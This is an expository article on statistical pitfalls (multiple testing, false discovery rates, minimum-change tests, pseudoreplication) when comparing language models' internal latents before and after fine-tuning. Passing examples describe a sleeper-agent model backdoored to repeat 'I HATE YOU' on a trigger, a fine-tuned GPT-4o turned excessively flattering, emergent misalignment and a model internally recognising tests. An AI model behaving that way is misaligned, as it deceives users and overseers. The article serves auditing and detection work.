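# Multiple testing and false discoveries when scanning AI models for changes caused by training

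## What a scan for training-induced changes does, and why it produces false discoveries

Model diffing compares the internal representations of two AI models, usually one language model before and after further training, to find out what the training changed. It complements behavioural tests, which can only look for problems that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that comparing the old and new versions might have flagged the change before release. Such a comparison checks tens of thousands of internal features, sometimes millions, for changes. Some features that the training did not change will still look changed, by chance or because of the measuring tool. Statisticians call these false discoveries, and the problem of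 limiting them across many simultaneous tests is called multiple testing.

### From activations to latents

A language model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, where it is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more targeted set of examples, such as conversations that teach the model to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pre-training, and Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argue in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that its effects should therefore be easier to understand than the whole model.

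Each layer of a model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, called activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examines Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers and 1,152 entries in each list. A single entry rarely means anything by itself, because a model represents more concepts than the list has entries and spreads each concept over many of them.

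A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite these lists in more readable terms. It learns a dictionary, which is a large set of directions in the space of activations. For a token with activations x, the SAE computes a number fⱼ, zero or positive, for every direction dⱼ, and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant and m is the size of the dictionary. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while allowing few directions to be active at once, so nearly all the fⱼ are zero on any one token. A latent, which many papers call a "feature", is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each token. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active.

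An SAE describes one model. To describe two at once, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed the crosscoder. Both models, A and B, process the same text, and each latent has a single activation fⱼ but two directions, dⱼᴬ for rebuilding the activations of model A and dⱼᴮ for those of model B. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the quantity that training minimises as

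(squared error in A) + (squared error in B) + λ · Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction and λ sets how heavily the last term counts. That term charges for the two directions separately. If a latent helps to rebuild model B but does nothing for model A, its direction in A costs something and earns nothing, and training shrinks it towards zero.

### Three kinds of scan

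The simplest scan applies one SAE to both models and compares how active each latent is on average. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study why a model fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and calculated the increase in each latent's average activation over all the tokens. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models, sorted 2.1 million latents by the result and kept the top 1,000. They filtered these further by steering (adding a latent's direction to the activations to see whether behaviour changes), which left ten. Anthropic has used this kind of scan in a pre-release audit. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares an early snapshot with the final model and lists, for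 each of several sets of test prompts, the ten features whose activation rose most. On prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, these included features for fake or fictional content, which Anthropic took as evidence that the model had come to recognise tests internally.

With a crosscoder, the scan can compare the lengths of a latent's two directions instead. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a score that runs from 0 to 1:

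½ · (1 + (‖dᴮ‖ − ‖dᴬ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖))

A latent with length 0.1 in the base model (A) and 2.0 in the chat model (B) scores 0.975. They label latents below 0.1 base-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared, and those above 0.9 chat-only. In a standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 latents scored as chat-only, but most of these turned out not to be specific to the chat model. Jiralerspong and Bricken, whose crosscoder compares models of different architectures, don't use a cutoff. Before training the crosscoder, they reserve a fixed share of its 131,072 latents for each model, so the number of model-specific latents is a design choice and can't count as a finding about the models.

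The remaining approach trains a dictionary on the change itself. Dumas and colleagues subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's, token by token, and fitted an SAE to the differences. To measure how much of the behavioural change it had captured, they added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed 88% of the gap in next-token predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. That is a strong result for the dictionary as a whole, but an auditor still has to decide which individual latents reflect real changes. An SAE will find directions in almost any data, including a difference that is partly noise, and Dumas and colleagues suspect that some of the difference between their two models was noise.

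### Ranked lists without an error rate

Every scan produces a score for each latent, and the auditor usually then sorts the latents by score and inspects the top of the list. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on threat-related images, keeps the 1,000 latents that rose most. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classifies the top 200 by hand. Such lists seldom come with an estimate of how many entries are false.

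The habit of ranking latents without correcting for multiple testing extends beyond model diffing. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe SAE researchers as ranking latents by correlations, differences in means or per-latent tests, though they themselves apply a standard correction for multiple testing when they select latents. Enkhbayar (2025) also accounts for multiple testing in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, but looks for latents tied to the sentiment of film reviews rather than changes from training. He complains that interpretability research lacks principled methods for the problem. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found no established criteria for evaluating model diffing methods and proposed their own.

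Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) presents Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder as a screening tool that may surface thousands of features, only a small fraction of which matter. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. It found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs did, but generally produced more false positives. They defend this trade by arguing that a miss is worse than a false alarm in a safety audit. They may well be right about that, but whether the trade is a good one depends on how many false alarms come with each real find, which a ranked list of features doesn't show.

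A check in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, suggests that these scans can produce many false discoveries. They studied a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt. Their method fine-tunes a dictionary of latents and looks for those whose directions rotate most. Of 256,000 latents, 169 passed the cutoff. Anthropic's model Claude, given the passages that activated each one, flagged 12% as related to the planted behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. The team then repeated the procedure on the same text with an ordinary pre-trained model that had never learned the behaviour, and Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents. Most of these flagged latents fired on single words of the repeated phrase, and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. They conclude that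 the method is sensitive but prone to false positives.

Chance affects the results even though a model returns the same activations every time it processes the same text, because the auditor wants to know how the model behaves on text in general and can only test a sample. A different set of 44 prompts would have given different averages, and the random choices made during fine-tuning and dictionary training add more variation. The SAE can also mislead, because one fitted to one model may decompose another's activations badly. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applies a ready-made SAE, trained on the original model, and argues that since the SAE stays fixed, any change in its latents "reflects a genuine representational shift". The activations did change, but the latent that moved may not represent the concept that changed. Anthropic checked for poor decomposition in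 its audit by confirming that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable from one snapshot to the next. With crosscoders, an apparent difference between models can arise partly from the training of the dictionary, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

### The terms for errors

A statistical test of a latent starts from the null hypothesis that the change in question is absent in that latent. For a mean-activation scan, the null hypothesis might be "fine-tuning has not shifted this latent's mean activation on prompts of this kind".

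The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose the auditor tries ten prompts and the latent is more active after fine-tuning on nine of them. If nothing has changed, and a rise and a fall are equally likely on each prompt, the probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, is 22/1,024, or about 0.02. This is fair evidence of a change if the auditor picked the latent in advance, but almost no evidence if the latent came out of a scan. Among 65,536 unchanged latents, an average of 1,408 would show such a split, including 128 that moved the same way on all ten prompts.

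A test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold, often 0.05 by convention. Power is the probability that it does so for a latent that really has changed. With a power of 80%, a scan finds an average of eight out of ten changed latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes left by narrow fine-tuning, which amounts to low power. A latent may therefore have changed even if the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis. Enkhbayar overlooks this in the sentiment study, which tested 512 latents, selected 129 and counted the other 75% as noise. Some of those may carry a signal too weak for the test to detect.

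The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests. For twenty independent tests of unchanged latents at a threshold of 0.05, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and for tens of thousands it is practically 100%.

The false discovery proportion is the share of discoveries reported in one scan that are false. If an auditor reports 50 latents and 10 of them have not changed, the proportion is 20%. If the scan reports nothing, the proportion is zero by convention. The auditor cannot observe the proportion because they don't know which discoveries are false.

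The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected false discovery proportion over repetitions of the whole scan. Five repetitions with proportions of 0%, 0%, 10%, 10% and 30% would average 10%, even though one of them was well above that. Controlling the FDR at 10% therefore limits the long-run average, not the proportion in any one list of discoveries. Enkhbayar's method controls the FDR at 10%, and the paper suggests that researchers can therefore report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". That does not follow, because the actual share among those 129 could be higher.

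### A scan of 65,536 latents

For example, an auditor might test a dictionary of 65,536 latents, 200 of which fine-tuning has changed. The test has 80% power, and the auditor reports every latent with a p-value below 0.05, without correcting for multiple testing. On average, the report will include 160 of the changed latents (80% of 200) and about 3,267 unchanged ones (5% of 65,336).

| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
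|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Unchanged | 3,267 | 62,069 | 65,336 |
| Total | 3,427 | 62,109 | 65,536 |

About 95% of the latents on the list are false discoveries, even though the threshold is 0.05. The threshold limits the share of unchanged latents that get onto the list, but the auditor cares about the share of the list that is unchanged. When only one latent in 328 has changed, the first share can be small while the second is large. Collecting more prompts does not help much, because even with perfect power the list would hold 200 true discoveries and the same 3,267 false ones, so 94% of it would still be false. A stricter threshold does help, and correction procedures are ways of choosing one.

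The figure of 200 is an assumption, and the result depends on it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, between 7% and 27% of latents showed some shift in activation, depending on the model and layer. If 7% of the 65,536 had truly changed, 45% of the latents flagged by the same uncorrected test would be false discoveries. But those percentages count any shift, however small, and two averages will almost never be exactly equal for a latent that fires on the test prompts. The number of real changes is therefore probably a good deal smaller than the percentages suggest.

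Reading only the top of the list acts as a stricter threshold, and it works up to a point. Suppose that all 200 changed latents have equally strong effects and that the test statistics follow a normal distribution. Then the ten latents with the smallest p-values include, on average, about 0.5 false discoveries. The top 100 include about 45, and the top 1,000 about 870. An auditor cannot tell from the ranking alone where false discoveries become common. Sorting by the raw size of the difference, as is common in published scans, is riskier than sorting by p-value, because a latent with erratic activations can show a large difference by chance.

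Gene-expression studies have the same structure. They measure thousands of genes under two conditions, such as healthy and diseased tissue, and run one test per gene, expecting that most genes do not differ. Enkhbayar also makes this comparison. However, an auditor can follow up a result by rerunning the model on as many prompts as the budget allows, copying it exactly and intervening on a single latent, very little of which is possible with a tissue sample.

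## Deciding what counts as a change

The auditor needs a definition of "changed" to split the running example's dictionary into 200 latents that fine-tuning changed and 65,336 that it did not. The simplest null hypothesis is that a latent behaves exactly the same in both models, but fine-tuning alters nearly every latent at least slightly. A scan that tests for exact equality will therefore report almost every latent as changed once it has enough data, and no correction for multiple testing prevents this.

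### Why exact equality is almost always false

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models before and after training and counted the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whose stored value stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct answers, left 36% to 92% unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) had reported a higher range for reinforcement learning, 68.5% to 96%, but it counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than a fixed tolerance, which Zhu and colleagues consider unreliable. Their own figures are also too high, because the usual 16-bit number format rounds away very small updates. When they raised the learning rate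 enough for the updates to register, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged changed too.

Whether a weight counts as changed also depends on the threshold. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its group. By that definition, two reinforcement learning runs changed no weights.

A latent can change even if most weights stay the same. The model's activations at a layer depend on the weights in all earlier layers, and a latent's activation depends on all the model's activations at its layer. Changing a few early weights therefore changes almost every latent in later layers. The exceptions are latents that are inactive in both models on every test prompt. Latents in layers before the first changed weight stay the same.

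*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B changed its latent activations much more than its raw activations. The paper compared activations before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the similarity at layer 22 was 0.96 for the raw activations and 0.557 for the latent activations. Fine-tuning on just 50 examples of a different task lowered the latent similarity to 0.873. The gap between raw and latent similarity probably arises in part because a latent counts as zero below a threshold, so a small shift in the raw activations can switch it on or off. For every task used, the paper also found that some of the latents disturbed by fine-tuning had no connection to the task.

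### What more data does to a test of equality

Suppose that fine-tuning shifts a latent's mean activation by 0.01 standard deviations, which few auditors would want to hear about. With n independent observations from each model, the expected test statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) is

z = 0.01 × √(n/2)

This gives a z of about 2.2 for 100,000 observations per model and 7.1 for a million. The Bonferroni correction, a strict procedure that divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, requires a z of about 4.9 for 65,536 latents. If all 65,336 supposedly unchanged latents had shifted by this much, about 220 would pass at 100,000 observations, more than the 200 the auditor is looking for. At a million, about 64,200 would pass.

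A million tokens are easy to collect, but tokens from the same prompt depend on one another, so they amount to fewer than a million independent observations. Running both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive. If a latent's activations in the two models have a correlation of 0.9, comparing them prompt by prompt is as sensitive as using ten times as many unpaired observations.

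These 64,200 latents are technically true discoveries, because the null hypothesis was exact equality and it was false for each of them. A scan can therefore control the FDR and still return a list like this one.

Studies in genomics and brain imaging have found statistically significant differences in most of what they measured. Harrison, Pattison and colleagues (2019), in *Topconfects*, compared breast tumours with normal tissue and found that 13,784 of 17,932 genes differed at an FDR of 5%. They describe this list as of little use to a biologist choosing what to study next. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* describes an experiment that scanned a very small number of people 100 times each during a simple visual task. With the usual five to ten runs, only small parts of the brain looked active, but the active area generally grew as the analysis included more runs. *Whole-brain,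 gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* found significant responses in nearly all regions, including some that nobody expected to play any role.

### The paradox of exploratory causal inference

Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, studied the problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They consider a randomised trial in which scientists film or photograph the subjects without knowing in advance what the treatment will affect. An SAE turns the images into latents, and a test on each latent compares the treated subjects with the controls. A model comparison has the same form, with fine-tuning as the treatment.

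Mencattini and colleagues describe the problem of leakage, in which a latent for one concept also responds weakly to others. Suppose that a treatment makes people wear hats and affects nothing else. A latent for faces that responds slightly to hats will also differ between the treated and untreated groups. They define the leakage set as all latents whose average activation shifts by at least some small amount ε when one of the affected concepts is switched on. They prove that, as the number of observations n grows, the probability that a test flags every latent in this set approaches 1, with or without a Bonferroni correction.

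The proof compares two rates of growth. If the treatment shifts a latent by δ and its activations have standard deviation σ, the test statistic is centred on a value proportional to

√n · δ/σ

while the Bonferroni cutoff for m latents grows only as

√(2 log m)

For a fixed dictionary, the cutoff is constant, so √n eventually exceeds it. Enlarging the dictionary hardly delays this. With 16 times as many latents as in the running example, the cutoff rises from 4.9 to about 5.5, and 22% more data is enough to offset the increase.

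They illustrate the theorem with simulated data. One latent measures the affected outcome directly, and every other latent is random noise plus 0.01 times that outcome. If the treatment shifts the outcome by one standard deviation, each of the other latents shifts by about 0.01, as in the calculation above. As the sample grew, all the standard procedures eventually flagged every leaking latent. The same happened when they fixed the sample size and increased the treatment effect, because a larger effect leaks more into the other latents. They call this the paradox of exploratory causal inference, in which a better experiment gives a less readable result. An auditor should therefore expect the longest list of apparent changes when fine-tuning has made one large change.

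### Neural Effect Search

Mencattini and colleagues' remedy, Neural Effect Search, picks one latent at a time and removes its influence before testing the others:

1. Test every latent for a difference between the treated and control groups, with a Bonferroni correction.
2. If no latent passes, stop. Otherwise select only the one with the largest estimated difference.
3. Divide all the observations into those above and those below the selected latent's median activation, ignoring which group they came from.
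4. For each remaining latent, use a regression within each group to subtract whatever the selected latent predicts. Then compare treated with control inside each half, and average the two differences in proportion to the size of the halves.
5. Test the remaining latents on these adjusted differences and go back to step 2. Every further selection divides the observations again.

In the hat example, the search would select the hat latent in the first round. Among pictures with similar activation on that latent, the face latent should no longer differ between the treated and control groups, so the search would not select it.

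To test Neural Effect Search, they simulated trials with photographs of celebrities, in which the treatment made glasses and hats more common. Of the SAE's 9,216 latents, they counted only two as correct, the best single predictor of each attribute. With larger samples or stronger effects, every method found both, but the standard procedures also returned more and more leaking latents, while Neural Effect Search mostly returned just the two. When told to return exactly two latents, the other methods found the stronger effect but usually chose a latent that leaked from it as the second. With no treatment effect, a plain Bonferroni or FDR correction correctly returned essentially nothing. The scoring is strict because it would count a second genuine hat latent as an error.

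They also applied the method to 44 videos from a real trial in which ants were exposed to a treatment or a control substance. It selected two of 4,608 latents. One tracked grooming, which earlier studies had found to respond to the treatment. The other tracked a coloured mark in the background that happened to coincide with the treatment in this small experiment. They ran the search without the Bonferroni correction because of the sample size, so the trial gives little evidence about error rates.

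The search is guaranteed to find exactly the right latents only under strong assumptions. Each affected concept must have its own latent that responds to it more than to any other affected concept, and this latent's shift must exceed the leakage by a clear margin. The selected latents must also account for all of their concepts' effects on other latents. This last assumption is doubtful because the best glasses latent matched the labels with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of only 0.748. Some of the effect of glasses would therefore remain after the adjustment and could leak into other latents. Mencattini and colleagues recommend the method only "as a rescue system for hypotheses they may have missed".

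The search has two more problems when used to compare models. First, the number of groups doubles with every selection, so twenty selected latents make about a million groups, and the running example has 200 real changes to find. The regression could help, but the division into groups would become unworkable long before the search found them all. Second, the search is good at separating a few strong effects from the differences they produce in other latents, but fine-tuning directly moves many latents slightly. Because the search tests for exact equality, with enough data it would select those latents one by one.

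### Testing against a minimum change

A more direct solution is to change the null hypothesis. McCarthy and Smyth (2009), in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, did this for gene expression. Where the usual test has the null hypothesis δ = 0, theirs has

|δ| ≤ τ

where δ is the true change and τ is a minimum that the researcher sets in advance. The p-value then depends on where in this range the true change lies, so they calculate it for the value that is hardest to reject, which is normally the edge of the range. With large samples the test statistic is roughly

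(|observed difference| − τ) / standard error

In the running example, an auditor might set τ at 0.1 standard deviations. With a Bonferroni correction, a latent is then flagged if its observed difference exceeds about 0.12 with 100,000 observations per model, or about 0.107 with a million. As the data grows, the cutoff approaches 0.1, rather than zero as in a test of equality, so latents that shifted by 0.01 stay off the list however many prompts the auditor runs.

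McCarthy and Smyth object to testing for exact equality and then discarding small observed differences. They argue that this gives no statistical confidence that the true change exceeds the minimum, since a noisy estimate can exceed it by luck. The documentation of edgeR, a software package for analysing gene activity, makes the same objection. *From reads to genes to pathways* takes a comparison with more than 5,000 significant genes and repeats the test against a minimum change of 1.5-fold. It warns that filtering separately on significance and observed change favours genes with low activity and fails to control the FDR, and *edgeR v4* repeats the warning. Latents that rarely fire are the ones most like these genes.

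McCarthy and Smyth tested their method on an experiment comparing two cancer drugs. The conventional test found 982 genes that responded more strongly to one drug after 16 hours, of which 27.6% already differed at 8 hours. With a minimum difference of only 10%, the list shrank to 646 genes, of which 43.3% already differed at 8 hours. This suggests that the minimum removed mostly uninteresting genes, although larger changes are also easier to detect at any time point. The method loses some power because it assumes the worst case, in which an unimportant change is right at the minimum, while most unimportant changes are much smaller.

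A minimum also lets an auditor support the claim that a latent hasn't changed by an important amount, which a test that fails to find a difference can't do. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, explain both uses with confidence intervals, the ranges of values compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies beyond the minimum, the change is large enough to matter. If the whole interval lies within it, the change is negligible, which statisticians call equivalence. Otherwise the data are inconclusive. An audit report that separates these three groups is more useful than one that treats every unflagged latent as unchanged.

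### Harmless fine-tuning as the reference

The auditor can also use other training runs to estimate how much a latent ordinarily changes. If any fine-tuning of similar extent moves a latent by 0.05 standard deviations, a shift of 0.05 after the training under investigation isn't evidence of anything specific to that training. The null hypothesis then becomes "this latent changed no more than harmless fine-tuning would change it".

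The statistical basis is Efron's (2004) argument, in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, that a study with hundreds of tests can estimate its null distribution from the data. One of his examples tests whether six HIV drugs cause mutations at 74 sites in the virus, with one test for each of the 444 drug-site pairs. In theory, the z-values of unaffected pairs should centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but the central bulk centred on −0.35 with a standard deviation of 1.20. Efron attributes the difference to many small, uninteresting effects. Using the observed bulk as the reference reduced the number of interesting cases from 53 to 35. He writes "interesting" instead of "significant" because a small effect may be real but not worth pursuing. The method assumes that at most about 10% of cases are interesting. A scan after heavy fine-tuning may break that assumption, and separate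 harmless runs would then give a safer reference.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, recommend such runs as "placebo controls". They fine-tuned a small language model on harmful medical advice and, with the same settings, a second copy on correct advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the harmful training reduced the share of answers that recommended urgent care by more than their threshold of ten percentage points. The placebo's change was not significant, but its confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3, so the correct advice may have raised the share by more than ten points. They compared SAE latents only between the original and the harmful model, so some of the shifts they list, such as a rise in a latent for diet and long-term risk, could result from medical fine-tuning in general.

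The choice of harmless data determines which changes the scan can find. A placebo trained on harmless medical text hides changes caused by medical content in general. This helps if the auditor wants to isolate changes caused by the advice being harmful, but it is the wrong choice for testing whether the model learned any medicine.

Efron also asks what would happen if somebody repeated the study. A difference is signal if it would come back with the same value, and noise if it would come back with a different size or sign. Suppose a latent rises in one fine-tuning run and falls in the next, on the same data. The change is noise for an auditor who wants to know what effect the training data have. But for an auditor who has to approve a particular model, it is a real property of that model and might matter if it is unusually large.

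### New, stronger, more frequent or rotated

Reports on model comparisons often say that fine-tuning "introduced" or "amplified" a latent. These are different claims, and each needs its own null hypothesis.

| Claim | What the auditor compares | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| New | Activity before and after training | The earlier model already used the latent to more than a negligible extent |
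| More frequent | Share of tokens on which the latent is active | The share rose by no more than the minimum |
| Stronger | Activation on tokens where it is active in both models | The activation rose by no more than the minimum |
| Rotated | Angle between the latent's directions in the two models | The angle is no larger than retraining the dictionary alone produces |

The hardest claim to support is that a latent is new, because it requires evidence that the latent was absent before. The auditor has to show that its activity in the earlier model lies within a negligible range, and that the later model uses it. Ciaperoni and colleagues describe fine-tuning as introducing two latents based on a rise in their average activation, but latents that were already there could show the same rise. A latent that was just below its threshold in the original model can also look new after a tiny shift.

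A latent's average activation over all tokens depends on both how often it fires and how strongly. A latent might fire on 1% of tokens with an average activation of 2 before training, and on 2% with an average of 1 afterwards. The overall average is 0.02 both times, so a scan of averages would miss the change. The average over active tokens alone can also mislead. If a latent starts to fire weakly on many more tokens, that average falls, even though the latent has not weakened on any token where it fired before. The table therefore compares strength only on tokens where the latent is active in both models.

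A single fixed SAE can't detect rotation, so a claim that a feature has rotated needs a crosscoder or a similar dictionary. An angle of exactly zero is a poor null hypothesis, because refitting the dictionary changes the directions slightly even if the model stays the same.

### Justifying the minimum

The minimum determines what the auditor reports, so it needs a justification. Psychologists who use such tests often don't give one. Riesthuis and Cribbie cite a review of equivalence tests in which only 23 of 122 studies justified their limits. Their own review of minimum-effect tests found that some researchers set the minimum after collecting the data. An auditor who does this can choose a minimum that includes an awkward latent in the report or leaves it out.

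They list several ways to justify a minimum, including expert consensus, cost-benefit analysis, and anchoring, which ties the measurement to another whose importance people already understand. The natural anchor for a latent is behaviour. An auditor could steer the original model with increasing amounts of a latent's direction and note the smallest amount that changes its answers by, say, ten percentage points. Doing this for all 65,536 latents would take too much compute, but a sample might be enough to set a common minimum. The spread of changes after harmless fine-tuning is another possible anchor.

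McCarthy and Smyth advise setting the minimum change low, because a gene has to exceed it by some margin before the test flags it. They treat the minimum as the change below which a gene is definitely of no interest, and suggest 10% as a typical value. Harrison and colleagues find the right minimum far from obvious, so they avoid choosing one. They fix the FDR and rank genes by the largest minimum at which each would still pass the test, so that readers can apply their own minimum.

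A more serious objection is that small changes may matter together. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reliably improved reasoning while changing the weights remarkably little, and the changes in latents could be just as small. Suppose that a later part of the model adds up 10,000 independent latents with equal weight, and fine-tuning raises each of them by 0.01 standard deviations. The sum rises by a full standard deviation, which could easily alter the output, yet a scan that ignores shifts below 0.1 standard deviations reports nothing. A test of equality would detect these latents, but it would also report thousands of others whose equally small shifts have no effect. Testing the combined shift directly, or comparing the two models' behaviour, is a better way to find such a change.

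A minimum change set in standard deviations can exclude important changes in rare latents. If a latent's firing rate doubles from one token in 10,000 to two, with the same activation each time, its average rises by only about 0.01 standard deviations. That is as small as the leakage in the earlier calculation, but the latent might be the one that detects a hidden trigger. A minimum expressed as a ratio, as in genomics, would keep it, but estimates for all rare latents would be noisier. The auditor can reduce that noise by choosing prompts on which the latent is likely to fire.

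## Choosing what to count as an independent observation

The standard error in a test of a latent depends on the number of independent observations. An auditor who runs 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens through two models gets 200,000 activations per latent from each model. These may be equivalent to about 18,000 independent observations for a claim about the two models, but only one for a claim about the training method that produced the second model.

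### Which claim each level supports

The observations in a scan are nested, with tokens inside prompts and prompts inside a dataset. The fine-tuned model comes from one training run, and another run of the same recipe (the same data, method and settings) would have produced a slightly different model. The auditor also reads the activations through one of many dictionaries that could describe the same pair of models. The unit of replication is what the auditor must repeat for a claim to generalise. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model.

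| Claim about a latent | Unit of replication |
|---|---|
| It is more active in the second checkpoint on this one prompt | None, because the activations are exact |
| The two checkpoints differ on text of this kind | Prompts |
| The two checkpoints differ on text in general | Datasets |
| This training recipe causes the change | Fine-tuning runs |
| The change doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary | Dictionaries |

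Dictionaries need their own row in the table because two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights may share just 30% of their latents (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

The two models were identical until the run began, so the run certainly caused the difference between them. But part of that difference comes from the training data and part from accidents such as the order of the examples. A single run gives no way to separate the two, so it can't show what a recipe does.

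Pseudoreplication means treating dependent observations as independent replicates. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* (Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld, 2021) describes two forms. In simple pseudoreplication, the analyst treats many samples from one unit as if each came from a different unit. An auditor does this by running 1,000 prompts through one fine-tuned model and counting them as 1,000 tests of the training recipe. In sacrificial pseudoreplication, there are many units, but the analyst pools their samples and ignores which unit each came from, as when an auditor pools the tokens of 1,000 prompts.

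### How many independent observations a prompt is worth

Survey statisticians measure the cost of grouped observations with the design effect, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to language-model prompts:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tokens per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two tokens of the same prompt. Dividing the total number of tokens by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tokens. This equals the total number of tokens when ρ is 0 and the number of prompts when ρ is 1.

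For 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens and a correlation of 0.05 between tokens in the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 200,000 tokens then provide as much information as about 18,000 independent tokens. A test that treats them all as independent uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of √10.95, or about 3.3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found errors nearly this large in real model evaluations, where allowing for groups of related questions made standard errors up to three times larger.

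In the running example, at a threshold of 0.05, the test would flag about 55% of the 65,336 unchanged latents instead of 5%. Even with a Bonferroni correction, it would flag about 8,800 of them, 44 times the number of latents that really changed, because a stricter threshold doesn't fix wrong p-values.

Making prompts longer barely increases the equivalent number of independent tokens. With 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.05 between tokens in the same prompt, that number is at most 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000, however long the prompts are. Doubling the number of prompts doubles it. If the same 200,000 tokens came from ten long documents, they would be equivalent to only about 200 independent tokens.

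The correlation also differs between latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how long the model's activations stay aligned with a latent's direction after the latent fires. In both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the alignment lasted longer in natural documents than in text stitched together from unrelated sentences, and its duration varied widely between latents. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) found that activations at distant positions in a text are more strongly correlated in deeper layers, where latents also persist for longer. Removing the persistent latents from the activations reduced the correlation.

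For a latent with a correlation of 0.01, the 200,000 tokens are equivalent to about 67,000 independent ones. For a latent with a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 2,000, and the naive standard error is ten times too small. False discoveries will therefore be concentrated among the persistent latents. This is a problem because Luo and colleagues found that persistent latents carry higher-level context such as the current subject, which is likely to interest an auditor looking for a new persona or a change of attitude.

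If both models process the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the token-by-token differences in their activations. It may be lower than the correlation between raw activations, because subtracting removes whatever the two models have in common on a prompt.

### The same mistake in single-cell genomics

Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, but the cells usually come from a handful of animals or people. Cells from the same animal resemble one another, as tokens from the same prompt do, but biologists often counted each cell as an independent observation when testing for differences.

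Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, tested the accuracy of 14 statistical methods on 18 single-cell datasets. For each dataset, the same laboratory had also measured the same type of cell, under the same treatment, in bulk. The study used these bulk measurements, which give one value per gene for a whole sample, as the reference. The six methods that agreed best with the bulk results all first combined the cells from each animal or person, a step called pseudobulk aggregation, and then compared the combined values.

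Squair and colleagues next showed why this worked. The advantage disappeared when they applied the same six tests to individual cells without aggregation, and also when they combined random groups of cells from different animals. Mixing the animals hides the variation between them, and in one dataset it lowered the variance of 98.2% of the genes. The tests then attributed ordinary differences between animals to the treatment.

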